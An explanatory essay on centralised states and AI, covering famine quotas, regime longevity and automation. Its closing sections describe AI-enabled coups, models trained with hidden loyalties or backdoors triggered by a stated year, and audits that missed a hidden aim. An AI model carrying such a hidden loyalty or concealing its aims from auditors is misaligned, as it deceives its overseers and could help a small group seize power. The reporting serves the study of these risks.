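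The famine must therefore have depended on how unequally the food was divided. Meng and colleagues found that provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine.

The size of this reversal depends on the version of the study. In an early draft, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), more food production normally went with fewer deaths. In the final version, the link in normal years is too weak to distinguish from zero. The link between more food production and more deaths during the famine remained, but it was clear only in the first two famine years and disappeared in the third, after the government had begun to respond.

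Officials exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap, so the researchers did not rely on reported production. They estimated each province's harvest from its weather, land suitability, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to production in more normal years. For 511 counties, they also gauged the famine's severity by how many people from each birth year were still alive in the 1990 census. Counties with better natural conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years.

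#### How a fixed quota starved productive places

Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the government procured grain. It took a larger share from productive regions and set the amounts in advance, based on past harvests. For example, the government might plan to leave every county with 200 kg of grain per person, but the harvest then falls by 30%.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive county | Less productive county |
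|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Amount the government plans to take | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 280 | 175 |
| Left if the government takes the planned amount | 80 | 125 |

At the researchers' calorie value for grain, 80 kg provides about 786 calories a day, slightly less than people need to survive. The less productive county has about 1,228. If the two counties, which have equal populations, had shared the remaining grain, each person would have had about 1,007 calories, and nobody in this example would have starved.

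These numbers are invented, but the researchers tested the mechanism on real data. Throughout the 1950s and 1960s, more people died where the harvest fell further below what the government would have expected from past production. By a rough calculation, the inflexible quotas explain 32% to 43% of the famine deaths, or about 5 to 19 million people, given the uncertainty in the total death toll.

Other causes must account for the rest. Meng and colleagues cite a study that attributes about 16% of the deaths to radical provincial leaders who took too much grain. The government had also moved farm workers into industry, and bad weather reduced the harvest. The figure from Meng and colleagues shows that rigid planning was a major cause of the deaths, but not that central planning must produce famine.

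The case involves misreporting as well as missing facts. The central government later blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests. During the campaigns against hidden grain, officials had reason to treat a true report of a shortage as a lie. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, several months after deaths peaked.

China avoided another famine without making its quotas much more flexible. The government cut its share of the harvest from a peak of almost 30% to about 10% by 1965 and imported grain to feed the cities. This left villages with more food when a forecast was wrong, although no later harvest fell as sharply as that of 1959. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout, even though its rigid quota system had caused one of the worst disasters in history.

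### Can AI capture local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI would make centralised control more efficient. AI could turn knowledge that was once only in people's heads into data that headquarters can copy, and process far more of that data than any group of managers. For example, Walmart can now find out from its till records which customers love peppermint ice cream, something Hayek's local shopkeeper knew first-hand.

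They support this with a model of a company, such as a café chain. Head office and the café managers each decide how much effort to put into improving the business, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. A manager who owns her ovens can still earn a living if she falls out with head office, so she has more reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes, but head office can coordinate the cafés better if it owns all the ovens.

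Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a formal version of Hayek's argument. If only a local manager can know what her neighbourhood likes, she should own the ovens she uses, because they are of little use to head office without her. If AI lets head office acquire her knowledge, the advantages of coordination may become more important.

Let N be the number of cafés and K the number whose information head office can process. Let λ be how many times more productive effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés, and α the fraction of her productivity that a manager would keep if she worked without head office. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

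λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with λ = 1.5 and α = 0.2, this is true once head office can process information from 81 of them. AI increases K, which favours the centre.

AI could also favour the managers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. This would raise α in the formula. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example, central ownership would no longer be certain to win, even if head office could process information from all 100 cafés.

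The dispute therefore depends partly on who gets the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 already used generative AI by late 2024. A government that wanted central control could try to prevent this by restricting powerful systems to its own agencies. AI would then centralise the economy partly because of a political decision, not only because it was efficient.

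#### What companies can and cannot prove

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that have already centralised decisions. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and its head office came to decide what each one stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today.

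Most of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue. Market concentration is also an imperfect measure of centralisation, because a large company may leave many decisions to its branches. There is still little evidence about AI specifically. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which more productive AI leads companies to employ fewer but more knowledgeable workers, with each manager supervising more of them. That could mean more control from the top or more discretion for the workers below.

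The step from a company to a national economy is even larger. Walmart's planners buy from suppliers at prices they can compare, watch what competitors charge, and find out from their profits whether a plan worked. A government that replaced all the companies with one plan would lose those signals. Goldfarb says he has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from the model.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) doubts that even an extremely powerful language model could cope with the kind of dispersed information Hayek described. But he also thinks AI threatens Hayek's case for markets, since a large share of humanity may soon get its information from the same model. People would then no longer bring much independent knowledge to their decisions, even if they were still free to make them.

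### How far AI answers the objections

Of the objections to central planning, AI and faster computers most weaken the claim that the calculation is too large. A central planner can already make usable plans for problems that Soviet officials could not have solved. But the economy may become more complicated as people use AI to invent products and change their plans faster. If the number of quantities to plan grew tenfold, the computation needed would grow about 3,000-fold by Shalizi's estimate.

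A weaker form of the claim that facts are dispersed still holds. AI can collect much of what shippers and shopkeepers used to know, because tills, phones and vehicles now record it. It is less useful for rare situations with few past examples, or for finding out whether people would like something nobody has yet sold. Entrepreneurs find that out by trying to sell it, often with their own money. A government could run its own trials, but it would need officials willing to propose ideas that might fail and to end their own projects when they failed.

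Misreporting is the most difficult of the three problems. Satellite images of the fields might have exposed the false harvest figures of 1959 in time to change the quotas, but it is harder to measure how much a factory could produce if its manager tried. Better figures would have saved lives only if Mao's government had believed them and taken less grain.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decisions to keep an advantage in turbulent times, when people must react quickly to what they see around them. A centre with AI might therefore run an economy well for years and still do worse than local decision-makers in an unfamiliar crisis, especially if managers had grown used to waiting for instructions.

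## How long heavily centralised states have lasted

People who believe that central control makes a state brittle often cite the Qin dynasty and the Soviet Union. If they are right, heavily centralised states should either fall early or stay calm for a long time and then collapse suddenly. A fair test of this prediction has to include the centralised states that have lasted for generations.

| State | Period | Years | How it ended |
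|---|---|---|---|
| Qin empire | 221–207 BCE | 14 | Revolts after a disputed succession |
| Song dynasty | 960–1279 | 319 | Mongol conquest |
| Ming dynasty | 1368–1644 | 276 | Rebellion, then Manchu conquest |
| Qing dynasty | 1644–1911 | 267 | Revolution |
| Soviet regime | 1917–1991 | 74 | Reform, a failed coup and the departure of the republics |
| East Germany | 1949–1989 | 40 | Emigration and mass protest |
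| North Korea | Since 1948 | 78 so far | Still in power |

The median autocratic regime in Geddes and colleagues' data for 1946 to 2010 lasted 14 years. The Soviet and East German regimes, which people often cite as examples of brittleness, lasted much longer than most. The Qin empire also lasted 14 years, though an ancient empire is only roughly comparable to a modern dictatorship.

### The Qin dynasty

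In 221 BCE the king of Qin defeated the last of his rivals and became China's First Emperor. He replaced the rulers of the conquered states with officials he appointed and imposed a single script, currency and set of measures. His government also conscripted huge numbers of people to build roads, walls and his tomb.

The First Emperor of Qin died in 210 BCE. According to Sima Qian, a historian who wrote about a century later, a minister and a court eunuch hid the death, forged an order for the eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The following year, rain delayed some conscripts on their way to a frontier post. Sima Qian says they rebelled because the penalty for lateness was death and they had nothing to lose. Revolts spread through the conquered states, and within about three years the dynasty had fallen.

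In this account, central control made the collapse worse. Two men who had captured the palace could command the whole empire, and a law that punished lateness as harshly as rebellion gave even cautious people a reason to rebel. In Granovetter's model, such a law would lower many people's thresholds for joining a revolt at once.

Historians doubt parts of the story. Qin laws that archaeologists found in an official's tomb in 1975 punished late labourers with a reprimand or a fine and made allowance for rain. Sima Qian served the Han, the dynasty that replaced the Qin, and may have exaggerated Qin cruelty. But the conscripts may have come under harsher military rules. Historians also disagree about how much the Qin collapse was due to the government's methods and how much to the speed of the conquest, which left many nobles alive who wanted their states back.

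Qin had governed its own territory in much the same way for over a century before it unified China. The Han dynasty that followed kept much of the Qin system and ruled for about four centuries, with one interruption, although it at first left much of the east to semi-independent kings. The Qin collapse is therefore better evidence against imposing central control quickly on people who resent it than against central control in general.

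### Secure emperors and a weak state

China's later dynasties show that a ruler can become safer while his government becomes weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022), the political scientist Yuhua Wang studied almost 300 emperors and found that the chance of an emperor losing his throne to members of the elite rose to almost 50% in the late Tang dynasty, around the ninth century, but was much lower from the Song dynasty onwards. By the eighteenth century the average reign was almost 20 years, about as long as in Europe.

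Meanwhile, the government's share of the economy shrank. Wang estimates that taxes fell from over 15% of output in the early Song to almost 1% under the Qing.

He explains both trends with what he calls the "sovereign's dilemma". If powerful families are united, they can build a strong army and tax system, but they can also depose the ruler. A ruler who divides them is safer but has a weaker state. In the eleventh century, for example, Emperor Shenzong promoted reformers who wanted to raise more money and soldiers to resist nomadic invaders. His personnel minister advised him to keep people of different opinions in government so that no one would dare to do wrong. Shenzong kept the reformers' opponents in power, which protected him but undermined the reforms. The Jurchen Jin later defeated the Song dynasty and drove it south.

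Wang argues that this strategy eventually brought down the empire by leaving the state too weak to cope with rebellions and foreign attacks. But the Tang dynasty lasted 289 years, even though coups toppled five of its later emperors, and the Song, Ming and Qing each lasted roughly as long. Dividing the elite seems to have made emperors safer without much changing how long their dynasties lasted.

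The historian Nicolas Tackett (2024), in a review of *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, disputes much of Wang's explanation. Wang argues that Tang officials had reason to want a strong state everywhere because they had relatives across the country. Tackett checked a sample of the data and found that many of these relatives lived around the capital, and that Wang had placed them in ancestral homes their families had left generations earlier. Wang's statistical evidence that officials with local family ties opposed Shenzong's reforms also rests on only forty politicians.

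Tackett adds that most historians no longer think China declined so early. In the eighteenth century the Qing built one of the largest land empires in history. He suggests low taxes could be a sign of successful delegation, since local elites had taken over tasks such as defence and welfare. Every prefecture also had some of its own people in the central bureaucracy, which gave local families a stake in the system. Tackett compares this to federalism.

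His criticisms weaken Wang's account of why the state changed, but not the finding that emperors became more secure. They also make the later dynasties poor evidence that detailed central control lasts. The emperor had enormous formal power, but his government left much of daily life to local families.

AI might give rulers a new way to divide the elite. José Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The government has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. Kaire thinks people who owe their success to Xi could become a base of support for him against established elites, although he says nobody yet knows how far this will go. If he is right, this would resemble how the Song emperors used examinations to recruit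 officials who had no aristocratic allies.

#### Did Europe gain from having no empire?

Rome once ruled most of Europe's population, but after its western half fell, no later state came close to doing so. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in his 2019 book *Escape from Rome* that competition among the many states that followed, and among rulers, nobles, churches and cities within them, helped modern economic growth develop in Europe.

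Europe had competing states, so one ruler's mistake did not bind the others. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he could ask Spain. When the Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese state could continue them. Competition between European states also led to centuries of war.

Scheidel's argument is mainly about innovation and prosperity. Many European states disappeared, so being small and independent did not make them last. The wider system of states could carry on while individual states disappeared one by one, as with the mites in Holling's divided enclosure.

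Other historians emphasise different causes. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that China's economy did not fall behind until about 1800, and that Europe then benefited from convenient coal and from its colonies in the Americas. India was also divided for long periods without industrialising first, so political division alone cannot have been enough.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Communist Party controlled senior appointments, the press, the army, the security police and the planned economy. It stayed in power through a civil war, a famine in the early 1930s that killed millions, and the German invasion of 1941, which led to about 27 million Soviet deaths. Anyone who argues that centralised states collapse under large shocks has to explain why the Soviet regime survived these.

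By the 1980s the Soviet Union faced smaller shocks. Growth had slowed, the war in Afghanistan was going badly, and in 1986 the price of oil, the export that paid for much of the country's imported grain, fell by about half. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to revive the system by loosening censorship, weakening the party's control of the economy and allowing contested elections. Politicians in the republics used those elections to demand sovereignty. In August 1991 a group that included the head of the KGB, the security police, tried to seize power and failed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

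Historians disagree about how much of this was inevitable. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic policy soon afterwards, stressed the country's dependence on oil and imported grain. The political scientist Mark Beissinger stressed nationalist movements, which gained confidence from one another's success. Stephen Kotkin and Vladislav Zubok gave more weight to Gorbachev's reforms, and Kotkin thought the old system could have survived in poor condition for much longer.

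Central control probably delayed the Soviet collapse and then made it faster. For decades it stopped rival parties and national movements from organising, but it also kept leaders from fixing an economy that worked badly. When Gorbachev relaxed control, few other institutions could hold the country together. Steven Solnick, another political scientist, compared what happened next to a bank run. Officials who saw others go unpunished for taking state property hurried to take some before it was gone.

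Russia's output fell by around 40% during the 1990s, though economists dispute how much of the fall was due to the Soviet system, the breakup of the Soviet Union or the way the new government introduced markets.

Loosening control does not always bring down a regime. China's leaders began to free much of the economy in 1978 but kept the party's political monopoly, and the party still rules. The Soviet case is therefore stronger evidence that political control is hard to relax safely than that every centralised state will collapse.

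### East Germany

East Germany had a centralised government and one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In 1952, its leaders replaced the provinces with districts that could only carry out decisions made in Berlin. The Stasi, the security ministry, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Together they made up more than 1% of the population. CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) mentions much higher estimates of 500,000 to two million informers.

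Control helped the East German regime at first. Soviet troops put down an uprising in 1953. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall, and from 1962 to 1988 only about 0.1% left each year. The 1960s and most of the 1970s were fairly calm.

The main shocks of 1989 came from abroad. Gorbachev would not use Soviet troops to save the East German regime, and in September Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands left, while protests at home grew. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not intervene. A month later an official mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied immediately, and guards opened the Berlin Wall to the crowds that gathered.

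In a June 1989 report, the Stasi counted about 2,500 people active in opposition groups and identified a core of about 60. It had found many of the people who would protest even when few others did, but the leadership could not learn from this how many others would follow them. Better surveillance also could not have replaced Soviet support. Historians still dispute how much the protests, emigration, government debt and the change in Moscow each contributed to the regime's fall, but few attribute it to a shortage of informers.

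#### What did the Stasi's spying cost?

Lichter and colleagues studied how this spying affected people's lives after reunification. They could not simply compare heavily watched places with lightly watched ones, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or poor.

Although the rest of the government was highly centralised, the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, and some recruited many more informers than others. The researchers used this variation to compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which should have been similar in most other ways. They then predicted each county's level of spying from the average in the rest of its district, to remove differences due to conditions in the county itself.

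The average county had 3.8 active informers per 1,000 people, but the figure ranged from 1.2 to 10.3. A rise of one standard deviation, or about 1.4 informers per 1,000 people, had the following effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more spying |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Lower by 0.10 standard deviations |
| Reciprocal behaviour | Lower by 0.18 standard deviations |
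| Intention to vote | Lower by 4.5 percentage points |
| Interest in politics | Lower by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Time spent unemployed | Higher by 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Lower by 1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income | Lower by €84, or about 5% |

The economic data cover the two decades after reunification, and people were assigned to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved. The researchers suggest that people who trust others less invest less in their education, which reduces their income. The effect on income was about the same as having 0.6 fewer years of schooling.

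The main weakness of this method is that something other than the level of spying may also have changed at the district borders. The researchers argue that this is unlikely, because districts could not make their own laws. They also found that the level of spying in the 1980s was unrelated to voter turnout, unemployment and self-employment in the same places before the Second World War. The peer-reviewed article, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), reached the same main conclusions.

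These results are unusually good evidence that surveillance can damage a society long after the regime has gone. They may understate the damage, because comparing counties with more and less spying cannot detect harm that affected the whole country equally. They don't show that spying shortened the regime's life. Spying could have helped keep the party in power while making people less willing to trust one another and take part in politics, as democratic institutions later needed them to.

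Cameras and software might damage trust less than informers did, since nobody has to suspect a friend of filing reports. But they can also watch everyone, which the Stasi could not do. We can't tell from the study which difference matters more.

### North Korea

North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the claim that extreme control must lead to collapse. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions. The government rationed most people's grain, assigned jobs and homes, required permits for travel within the country and classified families by their presumed loyalty.

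In the 1990s North Korea faced a shock large enough to bring down many governments. The Soviet collapse cut off cheap fuel and other aid, and floods damaged the 1995 harvest. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from a few hundred thousand to over two million, and many researchers put the number at between 600,000 and one million. Foreign analysts repeatedly predicted that the regime would fall.

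Central control made the famine worse. People depended on rations that no longer arrived, and the law restricted travelling to find food or trading for it. Many survived by buying food in illegal markets, which officials came to tolerate in return for a share of the proceeds. In 2009 the government tried to regain control with a currency reform that wiped out many traders' savings, but the resulting shortages and anger forced it to retreat.

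Researchers disagree about whether the North Korean regime survived mainly through repression, Chinese food and fuel, nuclear weapons or the relief that markets provided. Reliable evidence from inside the country is scarce. But if the markets mattered, the regime survived partly because it lost some central control.

North Korea also shows that a regime's survival is weak evidence of how stable other institutions are. The ruling family stayed in power through the famine, but the rationing system that most people depended on largely failed.

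### The record across many countries

How long a regime lasts depends heavily on how its rulers share power. Geddes and colleagues found that military regimes and personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, both lasted a median of eight years. Regimes run by a dominant party last much longer, typically about as long as an unbroken period of autocracy, which has a median length of 23 years on one common measure.

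Concentrating power does not always shorten a regime's life. Monarchs also hold much personal power, and monarchies fail less often than any other type. But they usually have settled rules of succession, and a ruling party has an organisation that can outlive its leader. Military regimes share power among officers but still tend to be short-lived, perhaps partly because the officers can negotiate a return to military duties.

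Personalist regimes also tend to end violently, with force playing a part in more than 80% of their falls. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. Rulers who expect this have good reason to resist leaving office. But one-man rule often arises where parties and courts are already weak, so it may not be the original cause of these outcomes.

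Dictatorships have lasted longer since digital technology spread. Democracy Digest cites an estimate by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years since then. This is weak evidence that technology was responsible, because short-lived military regimes had already become less common from the 1980s onwards, which would raise the typical lifespan even without digital technology. When the same researchers compared regimes over time, they found that digital repression had almost no effect on survival.

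#### Are centralised governments more erratic?

A country where a few people make all the important decisions may do very well under good leaders and very badly under poor ones. Weede (1996), in *Political regime type and variation in economic growth rates*, suggested that this could explain why earlier studies had found no robust difference in average growth between democracies and autocracies. Democratic rulers face similar limits, while an autocrat's personal inclinations can matter a great deal, so growth rates might vary more among autocracies than among democracies.

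The evidence supports him. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) found that the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) used data on more than 180 political units going back to 1789 and also found more variation among autocracies, both between countries and within countries over time.

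A difference of that size could matter more than a small difference in average growth. Suppose growth averages 2% a year under both systems and follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in democracies. A variance 4.5 times as large gives dictatorships a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Output would then shrink by more than 5% in about 1% of years in a democracy and 14% of years in a dictatorship. The dictatorship would also have many more booms, and people who lived through one might conclude that central control works well.

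Real economies may not follow this pattern so closely. Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016), in *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, found that party-based autocracies did better than democracies when growth was speeding up, but that democracies were more likely to avoid large collapses in growth. Official figures from communist countries were also unreliable, and could make growth there look smoother than it was.

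Rule by one person seems to account for much of the slower growth in autocracies. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared eight sets of economic data and eight ways of classifying autocracies. Wherever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes. Growth in autocracies with stronger institutions was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. Low private investment, poor public services and conflict seem to explain some of the personalist shortfall. Using AI to strengthen a ruling party might therefore have quite different results from using it to free one leader from his party's control.

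### Bremmer's J-curve

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that both very closed and very open countries can be stable, while those in between are the most likely to break down. In his account, a graph of stability against openness looks like a J. Stability falls as a closed country begins to open, then rises to a higher level as it becomes a mature democracy.

Bremmer (2025), in *Can democracy survive AI?*, thinks AI could change this shape in two stages. As AI spreads, the curve might become a shallow U, with both tightly closed and extremely open societies more fragile than before. Later, if a few governments or companies control the most advanced models, AI could strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies, reversing the J so that its high end is on the closed side. Bremmer thinks this is avoidable if decentralised, open-source models become dominant, though he accepts that they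 could also help people do harm.

The original curve fits the Soviet Union well, since the country fell apart while Gorbachev was opening it, but it fits the Qin dynasty badly, since the Qin fell without opening at all. The curve also doesn't show whether being half-open makes countries unstable or whether rulers open their countries when they are already in trouble.

Bremmer's prediction about AI is a conjecture in a newspaper column, without data to support it. It is also hard to test because he gives no date for the change from one stage to the next, so an autocracy could fall next year (the first stage) or grow stronger (the second) without contradicting it.

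### How much do these cases reveal about AI?

Comparisons of how long centralised states last should include every state of a certain kind, because studying only famous collapses leaves out the states that survived. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years, five had ceased to exist and Afghanistan had descended into warlordism. Of the other ten, five became democracies and five kept their communist-led regimes, including China and North Korea. Most of the 16 had been highly centralised, though Yugoslavia had given much of its power to its republics. Some highly centralised regimes fell and others survived, so centralisation alone cannot explain the difference.

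The 16 cases were not independent of one another. Several governments in Eastern Europe depended on Soviet support, and when the Soviet Union withdrew it, they fell within months of one another. Centralisation also coincided with other possible causes of failure. East Germany was repressive, North Korea is poor, and Qin had just conquered its subjects. With so few cases, no statistical method could reliably separate their effects from those of centralisation.

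The record supports the narrower claim that a centralised regime can survive for decades while the institutions people depend on decay or fail. It also suggests that the regime's worst dangers often come from a succession, the loss of a foreign protector or an attempt at reform. More information about ordinary citizens would not have removed any of these dangers. The First Emperor's court knew he was dead, East Germany's leaders knew they could no longer count on Soviet troops, and the head of the KGB helped launch the coup against Gorbachev.

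But none of these governments had AI. The Stasi needed informers and files to watch a country of about 16 million people, and the later Chinese emperors had to leave most local government to others. A ruler who could use AI to watch his officials as closely as he watches ordinary citizens, or to replace some of them, might avoid dangers that brought down earlier regimes.

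## What happens when rulers no longer need people's cooperation

Rulers of centralised states have always depended on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and on workers and taxpayers to pay for it all. These people could refuse, so rulers had to take some account of what they wanted. Some writers think AI's most important political effect would be to end this dependence. Their argument has four steps:

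1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of many people.
2. That need restrained them, and it helped to create and sustain courts, legislatures and elections.
3. AI can do much of the work for which rulers needed people.
4. As rulers come to need fewer people, the restraint weakens.

Almost everyone agrees that rulers have needed people's cooperation, but there is disagreement about whether that need is what restrained rulers and whether machines can remove it.

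### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

It is puzzling that people who hold power should ever give some of it away. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why elites have done so and found three main explanations:

- Governments that needed mass armies, and taxes to pay for them, offered political rights in return. Europe passed most of its universal suffrage laws around major wars.
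- Industrial economies needed educated workers, who gained bargaining power.
- Economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from poorer people's votes. Owners who could move their wealth abroad also knew that no government could tax it too heavily.

Von Knebel expects AI to weaken all of these. Drones would reduce the need for soldiers, and automation would reduce the need for educated workers. Wealth might become concentrated among the owners of computers and data. The rich would then have more to lose from redistribution and would no longer need workers, so they might stop supporting elections. Leaders who no longer needed citizens to fight for them could also use cheap surveillance and automated weapons to stop revolts early.

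Oil states offer a partial test. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government relies largely on income such as oil revenue, and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. People there tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its money to keep soldiers and powerful families loyal. Von Knebel thinks the most stable future autocracies might be those that share AI's profits as the Gulf states share oil money, because they would also be popular.

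Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It already had strong courts and parties when the oil arrived, which suggests that a government's independence from taxpayers does more damage where institutions are weak. Norway's government still needs workers and soldiers, so its case cannot show what full automation would do.

Many rulers have needed people's cooperation without being restrained by that need. For most of its history, the Soviet Union depended on millions of soldiers and an educated workforce without letting them choose their leaders. Von Knebel's review is of limited help with such cases because it focuses on countries where leaders themselves began the move to democracy.

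He doubts that the fear of armed citizens mattered much. Gun ownership and democracy are barely correlated, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But he cites research suggesting that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest. Both findings could be right, because people can also threaten a government by refusing to work.

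In Tunisia, the main labour federation organised strikes in January 2011 that helped bring down Ben Ali, and two years later it brokered talks between rival parties when the new democracy was close to failing. Egypt had no comparably independent federation, and its army took power in 2013. Egypt's army had also been much more involved in politics than Tunisia's, so unions can't explain the whole difference. Strikes put little pressure on anyone if machines can do the strikers' work. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that replacing workers with AI would concentrate wealth and leave civil society less able to resist.

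Rulers' dependence on people's cooperation seems to have been one of several reasons they shared power. Removing that dependence would make democracy harder to sustain but would not necessarily end it.

### What could machines take over?

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a state television channel, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Nobody has protested on Russian television since. Gunitsky and Schneier (2026), in *The AI Autocrat*, attribute this partly to tighter security and fear, but also describe a newer precaution. In 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people and that AI had generated their faces and voices.

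An army or a civil service is harder to replace with AI than a newsreader. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI eventually did most of the work a state relies on. They argue that governments and economies serve people for two reasons: people deliberately steer them through votes and purchases, and both need people to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because no state or economy has ever run without people.

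They look at three things that citizens now provide:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them and help them prosper. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, the government could tax those companies instead, and would have less reason to care about everyone else.
- **Security.** Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the communities they come from may find that they let it fall. Automated forces would remove both dangers.
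- **Law.** Judges and officials use discretion when they apply rules. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, it could become so complicated that people could not challenge a decision without an AI of their own.

Governments might adopt AI for each of these to keep up with rival states, cut costs and have officials who don't take bribes, without any plan to escape their citizens' control. Kulveit and colleagues think crime and petty corruption could fall while elections continued and citizens gradually lost influence. Such a country would look unusually stable if judged by how orderly it was.

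The rulers might lose power too. A minister who relied on AI to tell him what the law was, and what it ought to be, would be making few real decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore mainly about humans losing influence to machines, whereas von Knebel is more concerned with a few humans gaining it at the expense of others. Both could happen if a small group first used AI to escape its dependence on the public and then let AI run more and more of the government.

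The argument is theoretical, and its timing is the most doubtful part. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supply more than 80% of federal revenue. Voters could use the influence they still have to tax AI companies or to give every citizen a share in them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion against such measures. That is plausible, but no country has replaced enough labour with AI to show which side would win.

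### How many people have to obey?

A ruler can benefit from automation without replacing every soldier. In a hypothetical case, he needs six of his ten brigades to obey an order to fire on protesters. Each brigade of soldiers has a 50% chance of refusing, whatever the others do, and machines always obey.

| Brigades replaced by machines | Human brigades that must obey | Chance the ruler has enough force |
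|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 38% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 64% |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 89% |
| 6 | 0 of 4 | 100% |

Replacing 40% of the army removes most of the restraint, since the ruler can then manage with whichever few brigades are willing.

However, soldiers watch one another, as the people in Granovetter's crowd do. If all the human brigades obeyed together or refused together, the ruler's chance would stay at 50% until he had replaced the sixth brigade, and then jump to 100%. How quickly the restraint weakens therefore depends on whether soldiers can count on one another, so a ruler has good reason to keep them divided.

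When someone has refused an order, rulers have often found someone else willing to carry it out. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The government arrested him, gave his command to someone else and sent in troops from many units, who killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He is less willing to rule out such weapons than mass surveillance of a government's own citizens, because he thinks they also have legitimate uses in defending democracies.

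### Taking power with AI

A small group might also use AI to seize a state it does not yet control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three developments that would make this easier:

- Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. A president might order that military AI obey him personally instead of the law or the normal chain of command.
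- Someone who builds or trains a system could give it a hidden loyalty. Other agencies would then install it without knowing whom it served.
- A few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a date is a much simpler trigger than a political crisis, and nobody has shown that a model could secretly work for one person through months of complicated tasks.

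Davidson and his co-authors propose rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, even if a company's chief executive or a head of state orders it. Independent auditors would test systems for hidden loyalties, and developers would tell outsiders how capable their best models were. Several groups would have access to the most powerful systems, so that none could use them alone.

How well an audit works depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Auditors who are only allowed to question a model may therefore miss a hidden aim.

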